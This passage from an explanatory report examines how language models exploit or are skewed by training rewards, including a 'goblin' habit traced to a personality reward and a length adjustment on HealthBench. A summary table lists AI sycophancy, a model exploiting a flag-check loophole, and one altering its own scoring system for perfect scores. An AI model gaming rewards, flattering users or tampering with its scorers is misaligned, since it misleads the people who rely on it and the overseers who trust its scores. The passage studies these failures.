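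A later case was much less harmful, but OpenAI traced its cause in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for following a "Nerdy" personality setting, in which the model was told to use playful language. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

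OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs containing these words higher. Comparing outputs for the same task avoided the problem that Lamparth and colleagues had found with length bias. But outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature words in each output and rescoring it would isolate the effect of those words.

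The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit also spread to responses without it. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the setting. OpenAI also found many examples containing creature words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When developers reuse a model's outputs as examples, a later model can learn a habit even after the reward that encouraged it has been removed.

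OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

Bias can also distort the scores that developers use to compare finished models. HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores, deducting 2.99 points on the main version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. This adjustment reversed the order of two models: GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 58.7 to 57.0, while Astra rose from 56.9 to 58.3.

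### Sorting the cases

The failures in these accounts have different causes and need different remedies.

| Case | What produced the score | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's helpfulness training | A learned reward model | A learned evaluator with an ordinary bias or an anomaly, if the reward model was at fault |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Several signals, including users' ratings | Probably a learned evaluator with an ordinary bias |
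| Goblins in ChatGPT | A personality reward of undisclosed kind | Probably a learned evaluator with an ordinary bias |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the planted flag | A check for captured text | A hand-written scorer with a loophole |
| Mythos Preview's perfect scores | A scoring system that the model altered | Tampering |

None of these cases clearly involves a learned evaluator misjudging an anomalous input produced by optimisation. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare in commercial training, because developers would probably notice gibberish quickly and stop the run, whereas they can mistake flattery for good service until many people have used the model. DeepSeek's general warning about reward models for reasoning could also cover anomalies, but it does not describe the answers that exploited the reward models.

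These reports can't establish how often each type of failure occurs. OpenAI had to explain GPT-4o's behaviour because the public had seen it, but a company can abandon a failed training run without telling anyone. Developers also often make several changes at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and outsiders can't determine how much each one contributed without a controlled comparison.

Outsiders also seldom have access to the reward model, so they can't search for its errors or rescore the outputs. Even a relatively open paper can leave out important details. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects that the main text of the R1 paper describes its training data in a single sentence.

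In each of these accounts, the score came from outside the model, during training or in a test. None describes a released agent exploiting a critic inside itself. LeCun's proposed agent would use its internal critic to choose every new plan, so experience with language models that don't plan this way provides little evidence about how often the agent would exploit its critic.
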